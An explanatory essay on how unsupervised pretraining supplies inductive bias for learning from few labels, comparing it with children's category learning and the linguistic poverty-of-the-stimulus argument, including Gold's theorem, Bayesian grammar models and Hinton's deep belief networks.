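# Learning from few labels: unsupervised pretraining and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in deep networks

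## Labels, representations and the problem of too few examples

Unsupervised pretraining trains a neural network in two stages, first on a large body of unlabelled data and then on a small number of examples labelled with the right answers. Engineers use it because labelling is slow and expensive. It may also explain the old observation that people generalise from so few taught examples that the examples alone cannot determine which rule they learn. Linguists noticed a similar shortage in the speech children hear and concluded that learners must bring some knowledge or bias with them. This inference is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

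A two-year-old can learn to recognise a category from one named example. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes how a two-year-old who hears one green John Deere tractor named once then recognises red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers, but leaves out backhoes and trucks. A network that starts from random weights cannot do this. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network averaged only 63.6% accuracy over eight runs even with 30 training images of a new task, and the runs differed widely.

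The comparison is not quite fair, because the child does not start from random settings. Georgetown University reports that babies of three to four months can learn to tell zebras from cats, horses and giraffes, long before they understand the word "zebra". The adult in the story may supply little more than a name.

That name is a label, the answer that a teacher attaches to a training example. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning uses unlabelled ones. Children mostly get a mixture. *Sparse labels, no problems* (LaTourrette and Waxman, 2022) describes an experiment in which two-year-olds saw six pictures of an invented kind of creature. The children formed the category when they heard a name with all six pictures, and did just as well when they heard it only with the first two. They failed when they heard no names, and also when the names came only with the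 last two pictures. This last result is some evidence against a simple account in which a learner looks first and attaches names afterwards, but the whole lesson lasted about twenty seconds, so it is weak evidence about months of looking.

### Two points, endlessly many boundaries

Learning from few examples is hard because many rules fit them. Suppose a program reduces each photograph to two numbers, x₁ for how striped the animal is and x₂ for how much dry grass surrounds it. Zero is the average value of each, so both numbers can be negative. The learner gets two labelled examples, a zebra at (2, 1) and a horse at (−2, −1), and has to draw a boundary between them.

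The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the two examples correctly and amounts to the rule that striped animals are zebras. The horizontal line x₂ = 0 also separates them correctly, but its rule is that anything standing in dry grass is a zebra. Infinitely many tilted lines and curves work too. A third photograph, at (1, −3), shows a faintly striped animal on a green lawn. The stripes rule classifies it as a zebra and the grass rule as a horse, and the two labelled examples don't favour either answer.

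Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give an example with toy blocks. A small blue cube stays put on a table and a small red sphere rolls off. A learner that prefers to sort by colour predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put, while one that prefers to sort by shape predicts that it will roll off.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data it has seen. Gordon and Desjardins quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term is not pejorative here, since a learner without any bias could not predict anything it had not already seen. But a bias helps only if it suits the problem. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a learner that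 assumes two quantities are related by a straight line. Two data points are enough to determine the relationship if the assumption is true, but if the relationship is really a curve, no amount of further data will correct the error.

### Where the preference comes from

One source is the architecture, meaning the way the network's parts connect. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filter at every position, so what it learns about stripes in one corner also applies in the others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a restriction bias because it rules out some solutions, and argues that a soft preference usually works better. His running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. When the data points lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is straight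 too, even though countless other curves would pass through the same points, and it can still bend when the data do.

Architecture affects accuracy in practice. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on the same 135,484 labelled microscope images, sorted into ten classes including normal, dead and seven types of deformity. A convolutional network reached 89.9% accuracy. A plain vision transformer, which has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, reached 84.8%.

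The training method is another source, and we can calculate its effect exactly for the zebra and the horse. Suppose the learner computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "zebra" when the score is positive. Training adjusts the two weights to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the scores become more confidently right. It usually does this by gradient descent, which moves the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the zebra, that direction is (2, 1). For the horse, whose label has the opposite sign, it is −(−2, −1), which is also (2, 1). So wherever the weights start, they end up pointing along (2, 1), and the learner answers "zebra" when 2x₁ + x₂ is positive.

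This boundary lies as far as possible from both examples, about 2.24 units from each, against 2 for the stripes rule and 1 for the grass rule. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this is no accident. On any data that a linear boundary through the origin can separate, and with the standard losses for classification, gradient descent drifts towards the boundary with the widest margin, even though the loss contains no mention of margins. The drift is very slow and goes on long after the last training error has disappeared. (If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the limit can differ a little from the usual widest margin. The two animals here mirror each other, so it makes no difference.)

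Another training method gives another rule, even with the same labels and loss. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time. The version that always changes the more useful weight picks w₁ at every step, because the examples differ more in stripes than in grass. Starting from zero, it arrives at the pure stripes rule. For the animal on the lawn, the gradient descent rule gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, which means "horse", while the coordinate descent rule gives "zebra". Coordinate descent is right here, but it would have learned the grass rule if the two photographs had differed more in grass than in stripes.

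*Identity Crisis* (2019) studies an extreme shortage of examples in real networks. The networks are trained to reproduce the input picture, but from so few examples that two very different rules fit the data: copy the input, or produce the same memorised picture every time. Depth, starting weights and training settings determined where a network fell between the two.

The remaining source of bias is earlier data. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, showed mathematically that, under certain restrictions, a learner that has met enough related tasks can use them to narrow the set of rules it searches when it meets a new task of the same family. Children seem to do something similar. According to Smith and Slone, they learn to extend a name to things of the same shape slowly and with many errors, over the first 50 to 150 categories they can name. Rule and Riesenhuber (2021),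 in *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples*, found a similar benefit in a network that already knew 2,000 categories. A simple classifier built on its outputs could learn a new category from as few as two positive examples. But the network had learned those 2,000 categories from 2.4 million labelled images, so many old labels had reduced the need for new ones. The pretraining explanation rests on the claim that data without any labels can also supply a useful bias.

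Children and networks can also have quite different preferences when they learn from the same examples. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) showed 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network six pairs of invented objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. With one labelled pair, and objects that were easy to compare, the children scored 100% on categories that depended on shape, while the network scored 53%, barely better than guessing. On categories that depended on size, the network scored 91% and the children 69%, so the network does not seem to be simply bad at learning from few labels. The two were not closely matched, though, because the network received information about whether the objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, which the children did not, and the children had already spent years looking at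 objects.

### Representations, and how to use them

A representation is the set of numbers that a network computes from an input and that later decisions are based on. The pair (stripes, grass) is a very small representation. The raw photograph is a much larger and less helpful one, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, none of which indicates stripes by itself. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes the aim of the field as finding representations that make useful information easier to extract.

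Changing the representation can change the rule a learner learns, even if the labels and the training method stay the same. If we double the stripes number in the example, the zebra moves to (4, 1), the horse to (−4, −1) and the animal on the lawn to (2, −3). Gradient descent now settles on 4x₁ + x₂, which equals 8 − 3 = 5 for the animal on the lawn, so the answer changes from "horse" to "zebra". A representation that gives more weight to the features that matter therefore works as an inductive bias, and a good one lets a learner generalize well from a couple of labels.

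Self-supervised learning is the usual way to get such a representation without labels. It is a form of unsupervised learning in which the network predicts one part of its input from another, such as the next word of a text from the words before it. With pictures, a common variant trains the network to give matching representations to two distorted crops of the same image. Lautenschlager and colleagues did this with their 135,484 embryo images after removing the labels.

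There are two common ways to use the pretrained network. A linear probe leaves the network frozen and trains only a simple classifier on top, a weighted sum like the one in the zebra example. It tests what can easily be read out of the representation, and on the embryos it reached 86.4% using all the labels. Fine-tuning continues to train the network on the smaller set of labelled examples. With 5% of the labels, the fine-tuned embryo network reached 70.2%, compared with 45.7% for the same design trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped in the textbook exercise with 30 images, where a network first trained on 600 images of other things scored 69.5% when frozen and 76.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.6% from scratch.

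All these figures come from test images much like the training images. Robust generalisation is accuracy that persists when the data change, for example because of a new camera or a blurred picture, and a learner can do well on the ordinary test without it. When Lautenschlager and colleagues tested their model, without retraining, on 696 embryo images from another laboratory's microscope, it scored 81.3%, while an older model trained entirely with labels scored 75.9%. Neither result is impressive, because the task had only three classes and answering "normal" every time would have scored 68%. The representation may be part of the cause. It was learned without any indication of which differences mattered, and it sorted the original images mainly by the microscope that took them and only then by what was wrong with the embryo.

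More data can help, but it can take a lot more. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, note that networks trained on the standard collection of 1.3 million images do poorly on distorted pictures, while networks trained on collections orders of magnitude larger have reached human-level robustness.

### Label efficiency and total data efficiency

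Two hypothetical learners can both tell zebras from other animals in photographs with 90% accuracy. The first saw a billion unlabelled photographs and then needed only ten labels. The second needed ten thousand labelled photographs and nothing else. Which of them learned from less depends on whether we count labels or photographs.

Watcher learned from a thousandth as many labels as Pupil, but from about a hundred thousand times as many photographs, counting both labelled and unlabelled ones.

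Label efficiency is how few labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, while total data efficiency counts unlabelled examples as well. Even counting labels takes care. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey of software that looks for security flaws in code, warns that researchers state their label budgets in units that do not convert into one another. In the embryo study, 5% of the labels covered only about 168 embryos but nearly 7,000 labelled images, because the training set held some forty images of each embryo.

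A long period of looking at things without labels is a promising explanation for how a child could need only one labelled zebra, and in this respect the child resembles Watcher. It does not help explain how a child could learn from so little experience altogether, because it adds to the data the child consumes. The linguistic argument is mostly about this shortage of total experience, since the speech that children hear counts as evidence whether or not anyone labels it.

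In the embryo experiments, pretraining gave a large advantage when labels were scarce, but the pretrained network had seen all 135,484 images, while the network trained from scratch had seen only the labelled 5%. Once both had labels for every image, the advantage disappeared, and fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch all averaged between 88.0% and 88.9%. On this dataset, pretraining reduced the number of labels needed but gave no benefit when both networks learned from the same images.

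Children and machines still differ in how much total data they learn from. In a study reported by Temple University (2025), the psychologist Vlad Ayzenberg and researchers at Emory University compared how well children aged three to five and leading vision models recognise objects. The only models that outperformed the children had more visual experience than a human could ever have.

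## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics

The linguistic argument also starts from how little data a child gets, but its reasoning is much older than linguistics. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry, and the boy works out how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. Socrates concludes that the boy already had the knowledge in him. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) places Leibniz and Kant in the same tradition, since both inferred that the mind supplies what experience seems unable to teach.

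Noam Chomsky applied this reasoning to grammar. In 1965 he pointed out that the rule for forming English questions depends on how the words group into phrases, and over the next decade he came to use this example as evidence about what children are born with. By 1975 he held that the child's preference for a certain kind of rule "is not learned, but forms part of the conditions for language learning". Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, trace the name "poverty of the stimulus" to a 1980 book in which Chomsky presents the argument as a variant of a classical one in the theory of knowledge.

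### The premises

People have used the name for many different things. Pullum and Scholz list thirteen claims that writers mix together under it, for example that children learn fast, or that the speech they hear is full of slips and false starts. The version that matters here has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adult speakers follow a particular rule.
2. There are rival rules that a learner could have adopted instead.
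3. The evidence that children receive does not exclude all the rivals.
4. Children reliably arrive at the adult rule all the same.
5. So children bring something with them that favours the adult rule.

The "something" in the conclusion is an inductive bias, and nothing in the argument restricts it to language. *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), a defence of the argument co-written by Chomsky, begins with an example about bees. In a 1994 experiment, novice bees could forage only on a few sunny late afternoons, when the sun was in the direction of the food. On their first heavily overcast morning, the bees still found the food. Back in the hive, they danced the signal for "fly away from the sun", which was correct for the morning. Their earlier flights to the food, all towards the sun, fitted the rule that the food always lies in the sun's direction,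 but the bees did not adopt that rule.

The bee case is unusually clear because the experimenters controlled what the bees had seen. Researchers don't have that control over what children hear, so most of the dispute about language concerns the third premise.

### Two rules for English questions

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a small verb such as *is*, *can* or *will*, to the front. *The zebra is hungry* becomes *Is the zebra hungry?* A child who hears many such sentences could settle on either of these rules:

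- Word-order rule: move the first auxiliary in the statement to the front.
- Hierarchical rule: move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

The rules agree on every statement that has only one auxiliary, however long it is. They come apart on *The zebra that is limping is hungry*. The first *is* is the fourth word, so the word-order rule moves that one and produces *Is the zebra that limping is hungry?*, which no adult speaker accepts. The hierarchical rule needs the words grouped into phrases first: [the zebra that is limping] [is hungry]. The fourth word now sits inside the subject. The auxiliary of the main clause is the sixth word, and moving it gives *Is the zebra that is limping hungry?*

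As with the striped animal on the lawn, two rules agree on all the examples so far and disagree on a new one. Here too, there are more than two candidates. "Move the last auxiliary" gets the limping zebra right but fails on *The zebra is chasing a lion that is limping*. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, add the rule "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". This rule works for *The zebra is hungry*, where *is* comes third, and a learner without any bias would have to find evidence against it, however silly it sounds.

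Chomsky argued that the word-order rule looks simpler because it requires only a sequence of words, while the hierarchical rule requires phrases, which nobody can hear directly. One might therefore expect a general-purpose learner that favors simple rules to try the word-order rule first.

### What children do

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested which rule children use to form yes/no questions. They gave children aged three years two months to five years eleven months prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". A child who used the word-order rule, which moves the first *is* to the front, would reply *Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?* According to Legate and Yang, none of the children made this error.

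The children did make other errors. Perfors and colleagues mention questions like *Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?*, which has one auxiliary too many. Both auxiliaries in the statement are *is*, so the extra one at the front could be a copy of either, and it is hard to tell which rule the child used. A 2008 study by Ambridge, Rowland and Pine used other auxiliaries, and children of six and seven sometimes said things like *Can the boy who run fast can jump high?*, which is exactly what the word-order rule produces. Pullum and Scholz also describe a small experiment with eleven Japanese teenagers who had learned simple English questions but not yet relative clauses. One of them made the word-order error, and three found ways to avoid the construction. So the fourth premise holds as a strong tendency, but it is wrong to claim that children never make the error.

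### How often children hear the deciding sentences

Only questions like the one about the limping zebra give direct evidence for one rule over the other. Chomsky said in 1980 that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without encountering relevant evidence. He did not count how often such questions occur, and remarked that "nobody in his right mind" would try to record everything a person hears.

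Pullum and Scholz looked for deciding questions, mostly in text that was easy to search. The fifteenth question they came to in the *Wall Street Journal* was one, and they estimated that at least about 1% of questions were. They combined this estimate with Hart and Risley's study of family talk, in which the children who heard the least, those in families on welfare, had heard about 10 million words by the age of three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of parents' utterances were questions, so these children would have heard 750,000 questions, including 7,500 deciding ones. Even if the 1% estimate were ten times too high, they would have heard 750.

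But the *Wall Street Journal* differs from the speech children hear. Legate and Yang searched transcripts of adults talking to two children, Nina and Adam. Nina's transcripts contain 46,499 sentences, of which 20,651 are questions. Fourteen were deciding questions, all of the type *Where's the other dolly that was in here?* rather than yes/no questions. They count as evidence because English moves an auxiliary in such questions too, and the word-order rule would have moved *was*, giving *Where was the other dolly that in here is?* (Three of the fourteen are doubtful, since a child could analyse them as having no movement.) Adam's transcripts contain 4 deciding questions out of 8,889. Deciding questions therefore made up 0.068% of the questions in Nina's transcripts and 0.045% in Adam's, far below 1%.

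To judge whether that is too little to learn from, Legate and Yang compare it with the evidence for another rule English-speaking children learn at around three, that sentences must have a subject. Linguists often take the decisive evidence for this rule to be sentences with a dummy subject, such as *There is a zebra*. These made up about 1.2% of a sample of 11,214 adult sentences. Nina's fourteen questions make up 0.03% of all the sentences addressed to her, about a fortieth of that share. Legate and Yang conclude that children cannot be learning the question rule from examples.

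The two sides are closer than they sound. If we apply the shares from Nina and Adam to the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's estimate, a child would still hear roughly 340 to 510 deciding questions by the age of three, which is not far from their cautious figure of 750. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a few hundred examples are enough, and neither had a worked-out learning procedure that could answer this. The yardstick is a reasonable attempt, but it assumes that two things learned at the same age need about the same number of examples, which is false if other sentences help more with learning one than the other.

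### Four kinds of evidence

Positive evidence shows what a language allows, and negative evidence shows what it excludes. Direct evidence consists of examples of the very construction being learned, while indirect evidence comes from related constructions, or from what the learner fails to hear. For the question rule, the combinations look like this:

- Direct positive: someone asks *Is the zebra that is limping hungry?*
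- Direct negative: a parent tells the child that *Is the zebra that limping is hungry?* is wrong.
- Indirect positive: the child hears *The zebra that is limping is hungry* and *I saw the zebra that is limping*, and can gather that *the zebra that is limping* is a unit that turns up in different places.
- Indirect negative: the child never hears the wrong version, although people had occasions to use it.

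Children get little direct negative evidence, the closest thing in grammar learning to a label. Pearl notes in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* that parents seldom correct grammar explicitly and that children seem to ignore the corrections they do get. More often, a parent repeats the child's sentence in the correct form. The child can learn from this only if they notice that the parent meant it as a replacement.

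The lack of negative evidence matters because positive examples cannot exclude a rule that is too permissive. Pullum and Scholz credit the linguist Robert Freidin with pointing this out for English questions. The question *Is the zebra that is limping hungry?* refutes the word-order rule but is compatible with the rule "move any auxiliary you like", which allows both the correct question and the incorrect one.

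### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold formalized this difficulty. In his setting a language is a set of sentences. A learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from the language, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

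The proof shows that a learner that succeeds on every finite language must fail on some infinite one. An example is the infinite language *The zebra is hungry*, *The zebra is very hungry*, *The zebra is very very hungry*, and so on. We repeat the first sentence until the learner guesses the language that contains only that sentence, which it must eventually do, or it would fail on that language. We then repeat the second sentence until the learner guesses the language with just the first two, and continue in the same way with the third and later sentences. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, so the presentation is fair, but the learner never stops changing its guess and so fails. A learner that guessed the infinite language early would instead fail on a finite one, because no sentence it heard could show that its guess was too large.

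Gold also showed that the problem disappears for a very wide class of languages if the learner is told whether each string of words belongs to the language. If the learner guesses a language that is too large, these labels eventually provide a counterexample.

People have often read the theorem as a proof that children cannot learn grammar from experience, which Pullum and Scholz call a gross overstatement. One reason is that the theorem requires the learner to cope with every finite language, which no child has to do. Learning from positive examples becomes possible if we suitably restrict the class of languages, so the theorem does support the idea that a learner needs some restriction. It also requires the learner to succeed on every possible order of presentation, including the one in the proof, where the speaker, unlike a parent, watches the learner's guesses and chooses sentences to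 overturn them.

The most important omission is probability, which Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, say arguments from missing negative evidence usually neglect. Once a learner can assume something about how often sentences occur, a sentence's absence becomes informative. If speakers who followed the rule "move any auxiliary you like" chose the wrong auxiliary half the time, the chance that they would produce fourteen correct deciding questions in a row, as in Nina's transcripts, would be 1 in 2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. A learner comparing this rule with the hierarchical one would soon favour the hierarchical one without being corrected. Perfors and colleagues cite general results of this kind, going back to James Horning's work in 1969, showing that grammars are learnable in a probabilistic sense from positive examples under suitable assumptions about the input.

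### From some bias to an innate one

If all four premises hold, it follows only that children have some bias, whatever its source, that favours the adult rule. Linguists have often drawn the much stronger conclusion that this bias is innate and specific to language. Legate and Yang infer that a piece of knowledge is innate directly from the premise that experience underdetermines it. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, similarly infer that our biological endowment must be responsible for much of what we know.

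Perfors and colleagues point out that this step needs the premise that the child could not have learned the bias itself, or at least not before learning the rule it supports. Pearl makes the same point by insisting that "prior" does not mean "innate", since a child may have learned the bias earlier from other data. Pretraining bears on the linguistic argument because this premise excludes a bias learned earlier from unlabelled data.

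Even with that premise, the bias need not be specific to language. It could be a general preference for simple explanations, or a limit on memory. The strong conclusion requires a further premise, that no such general bias would be enough. Both gaps are easy to miss in Pullum and Scholz's formal version of the argument, because its first line is that children learn either purely from data by general methods or with the help of innate linguistic knowledge. They accept this for the sake of argument and admit that it may be a false choice.

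Not all biases can be learned. Something must explain why children exposed to speech learn a language while, in Pearl's example, kittens and rocks don't. Nearly everyone in the debate therefore accepts that something is innate, and the serious disagreement is about whether it includes anything specific to language.

### The Bayesian reply

Perfors and colleagues tried to show that a learner could work out from ordinary speech that language is hierarchical. Their learner can represent both hierarchical grammars and several kinds of linear ones, and starts with no preference between the kinds. It scores each grammar by Bayes' rule:

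P(G, T | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G | T) × P(T)

Here D is the data, G a particular grammar and T its type. P(T) is the same for every type. P(G | T) is higher for simpler grammars, and P(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data closely and assign little probability to sentences that nobody says. The best grammar therefore balances simplicity against fit.

The data were 21,671 sentences that adults said to Adam. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, which left 2,336 distinct sentence patterns, and removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complex types. They then compared grammars that could account for all the patterns. One grammar listed the patterns, and another allowed any part of speech to follow any other. The more serious linear grammars were regular grammars, which build a sentence strictly from one end to the other. The hierarchical ones were context-free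 grammars, in which a phrase such as *the zebra that is limping* is a unit that can go in different places. The table gives the scores of the main hand-written grammars as natural logarithms, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Rules | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| List of all patterns | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Anything follows anything | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
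| Best regular grammar | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Best hierarchical grammar | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The hierarchical grammar fits the data slightly worse than the regular one, but its greater simplicity more than makes up for this. It is simpler because it can reuse the same rules for noun phrases in different positions, while a regular grammar needs separate rules for each. The difference of 101 between the totals makes the hierarchical grammar about 10⁴³ times more probable. Automated searches for better grammars did not change the ranking. When the data had very little variety, the linear grammars scored best, and for the eight most common patterns, the plain list scored best.

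The winning grammar could also produce *Can eagles that are alive fly?*, although Adam's transcripts contain no question of this form, and it rejected *Are eagles that alive can fly?* It had rules for simple questions and for noun phrases with relative clauses, which together produce the complex question. The regular grammars could produce neither version. This shows that indirect evidence can be powerful, which is a problem for any argument that counts only the questions that would directly decide between the candidate rules.

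The result has limits, some of which Perfors and colleagues point out. The learner is given the parts of speech and can already represent hierarchical grammars. Unlike a child, it also doesn't need to search efficiently for good grammars. The most worrying limit is that the linear grammars did much better when the researchers counted every occurrence of a sentence instead of counting each pattern once. The hierarchical grammar did better again in a model that assumes, plausibly, that speakers sometimes repeat whole sentences from memory, but the researchers could search that model only approximately.

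### The nativist answer

Berwick and colleagues accept that the Bayesian learner finds hierarchical grammars, but reply that the question was whether it would learn rules that depend on hierarchical structure. A sentence can have phrase structure even if the rules that operate on it ignore that structure. For example, a learner who knows that *the zebra that is limping* is a phrase could still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues assume that any reasonable way of learning rules over phrases would lead to hierarchical rules. Berwick and colleagues call this inference fallacious because counting only such methods as "reasonable" already assumes the missing bias toward hierarchical rules.

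They also think that the target of explanation has been too narrow, because speakers know what questions mean as well as which strings of words are acceptable. *Can eagles that fly eat?* means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It cannot mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that is a sensible question and the words would suit it. The restriction holds even when the only permitted meaning is bizarre. *Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?* would make sense if it meant "Did the hiker who was lost keep walking in circles?", but speakers hear a question about whether a hiker who lost was kept walking in circles. The Bayesian grammars cannot explain these restrictions on meaning, because they only sort strings of words into possible and impossible ones and don't connect a question with its corresponding statement.

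The objection succeeds against the claim that the Bayesian model explains how children learn the question rule, but Perfors and colleagues say they are not making that claim. It gives less support to the strong conclusion, because Berwick and colleagues describe the missing constraint as "presumably language-specific" but do not show that a general learner with access to meanings would fail to find it.

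They do suggest how to test part of this. One could give both the hierarchical and the linear grammars extra rules that relate questions to statements, using either a version that is sensitive to phrase structure or one that isn't. One could then see which of the four combinations a Bayesian learner prefers. They leave the outcome open, because such rules make a grammar shorter but can also make it generate many sentences that nobody says.

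## The argument that unlabelled data makes up for scarce labels

Many machine-learning researchers agree with linguists such as Chomsky that a learner needs a bias, but think that most of it can come from data without labels. We can write their argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few labelled examples fit many rules, so they cannot determine which rule to learn.
2. The learner also receives a huge amount of unlabelled input.
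3. The structure of that input is informative about the labels.
4. A network can find this structure without any labels.
5. So a network that has found the structure needs only a few labels.

Premise 3 is the least obvious. Suppose the learner from the zebra example has seen ten thousand unlabelled photographs. Most of the animals are either heavily striped or plain, and both kinds appear with every amount of dry grass, so the photographs form two clumps. If the learner is built to give everything in a clump the same name, it will draw its boundary between the clumps and need only one label from each. The faintly striped animal on the lawn falls in the striped clump, so the learner labels it "zebra". But if the photographs had clumped by grass, the same learner would have adopted the grass rule. Theorists have proved that premise 3 holds for some problems and fails for others.

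The conclusion concerns label efficiency only. Premise 2 takes a great deal of data for granted.

### Redundancy and the poverty of labels

The idea is older than today's deep networks. In *Unsupervised Learning* (1989), the neuroscientist Horace Barlow asked what the brain can do with sensory messages that arrive without reward or punishment. He answered that these messages are redundant, meaning that one part often predicts another. For example, three stripes on a zebra's flank make a fourth likely. White noise has no redundancy, so it contains nothing to learn.

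Barlow thought that the brain uses these regularities to build a model of what usually happens, and that ordinary learning depends on this model. To notice that the word "zebra" goes with stripes, for example, a child needs some idea of how common stripes are when nobody says "zebra".

Labels contain little information. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) note in *Deep Learning for AI* that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits on average, or 10 bits for 1,024 categories. A bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. In *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues call this "the label poverty problem" and list two solutions, either working very hard to get more labels or learning features from unlabelled data.

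### Hinton's arithmetic

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, quantified this contrast in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so there are about 10⁵ synapses to set per second of life. These figures are rough, since 10⁹ seconds is only 32 years. Labels of 10 bits each would have to arrive 10,000 times a second to provide enough constraints. Hinton argued that only perception can provide 100,000 constraints a second, so the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning.

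*Towards Machine Intelligence* (2016) draws a similar conclusion from the same figures, but treats them as a measure of storage capacity. It says the synapses have enough room to store 10⁵ bits per second over a lifetime. This is weaker support, since having room for information does not show that the brain needs it.

A more careful version of Hinton's calculation casts doubt on it. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) cites an estimate that the human visual system can carry 10⁷ bits per second. It assumes that redundancy makes the real flow of information a hundred times smaller, which gives Hinton's figure of 10⁵ bits per second. At that rate, the senses would need 133 years to supply the roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ bits that specify all the synapses. A five-year-old who had never slept would have received about 4% of them. If every synapse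 needed its own piece of information, five-year-olds should be much less capable than they are.

Artificial networks don't need one piece of information per weight either. Hinton's *UCL Tutorial on: Deep Belief Nets* lists a network with 1,000 hidden units that learned to read handwritten digits from labels alone. It has about 794,000 weights. The 60,000 labels in the standard training set contain at most 200,000 bits, or about one bit for every four weights. Yet the network misread only about 1.6% of new digits. As with the zebra and the horse, the training method can supply preferences that are missing from the labels.

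In his talk *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton also uses the two numbers to make a different point. He says that synapses are much easier to get than training cases, so it makes sense for a brain to have a great many of them and to add random noise to its signals, which makes the network less likely to fit accidents in the data. If that works, a brain can learn with fewer constraints than synapses, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that most learning has to be unsupervised. But it does give good reason to think that a learner that used only labels would discard nearly all of its evidence.

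In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?*, Hinton (2005) had earlier applied similar reasoning to innate knowledge. He asks whether our perceptual abilities come from a few million generations of evolution or from a few hundred million seconds of seeing. Natural selection receives one number per organism, its fitness, while the senses can provide millions of bits every second. He therefore bets that evolution mainly gave us a good learning algorithm.

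This is a good reason to doubt that evolution set our synapses one by one, but it hardly counts against an innate preference for hierarchical rules. If a learner can already represent both hierarchical and non-hierarchical grammars, one bit is enough to specify which kind it tries first.

### Deep belief networks

Premise 4 requires a method that works, and for a long time nobody had a good one for networks with many layers. Hinton (2006), in *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*, describes the method that changed this. It trains a stack of layers called a deep belief network on pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer has 500 feature detectors, all connected to every pixel, and learns as follows:

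1. Show the network a picture. Each detector switches on with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the pixels.
2. Use the same connections in reverse to make a reconstruction of the picture from the active detectors.
3. Run the detectors again on the reconstruction.
4. Change each weight by Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩recon).

Here sᵢ is 1 if pixel i is on and 0 if it is off, and sⱼ is the same for detector j. The angle brackets give how often both are on together, first with real pictures and then with reconstructions, and ε sets the size of the step. A connection gets stronger if its pixel and detector are on together more often with real pictures than with reconstructions. Learning stops when the two frequencies match.

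A second layer of 500 detectors then learns in the same way, treating the first layer's activity as if it were a picture, and a third layer of 2,000 learns from the second layer's activity. Training uses labels only after this, when gentle gradient descent fine-tunes all the layers to identify the digits.

Hinton uses a picture of a dog to explain why the features should help. The pixels depend on hidden causes such as the dog's position, size and shape. Some of these causes predict the name "dog" well, and the name has a simpler relation to them than to the pixels. A network that has found the causes has therefore already learned most of what it needs to name the dog, and training on labels has to change the features only slightly.

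The pretrained network misread about 1.12% of new digits, compared with 1.6% for the best published network trained with labels alone. The first layer is more interesting, because most of its detectors came to respond to small patches of the picture even though the method had no information about which pixels were neighbours. It would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. The network thus learned from unlabelled pictures that nearby pixels are related, an inductive bias that designers build into convolutional networks.

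However, this did not test learning from few labels, because the fine-tuning used 50,000 labelled digits and another 10,000 to decide when to stop training. The benefit was also smaller when networks had other advantages. The tutorial reports that pretraining reduced the error rate from 0.49% to 0.39% in convolutional networks trained with 600,000 extra distorted digits.

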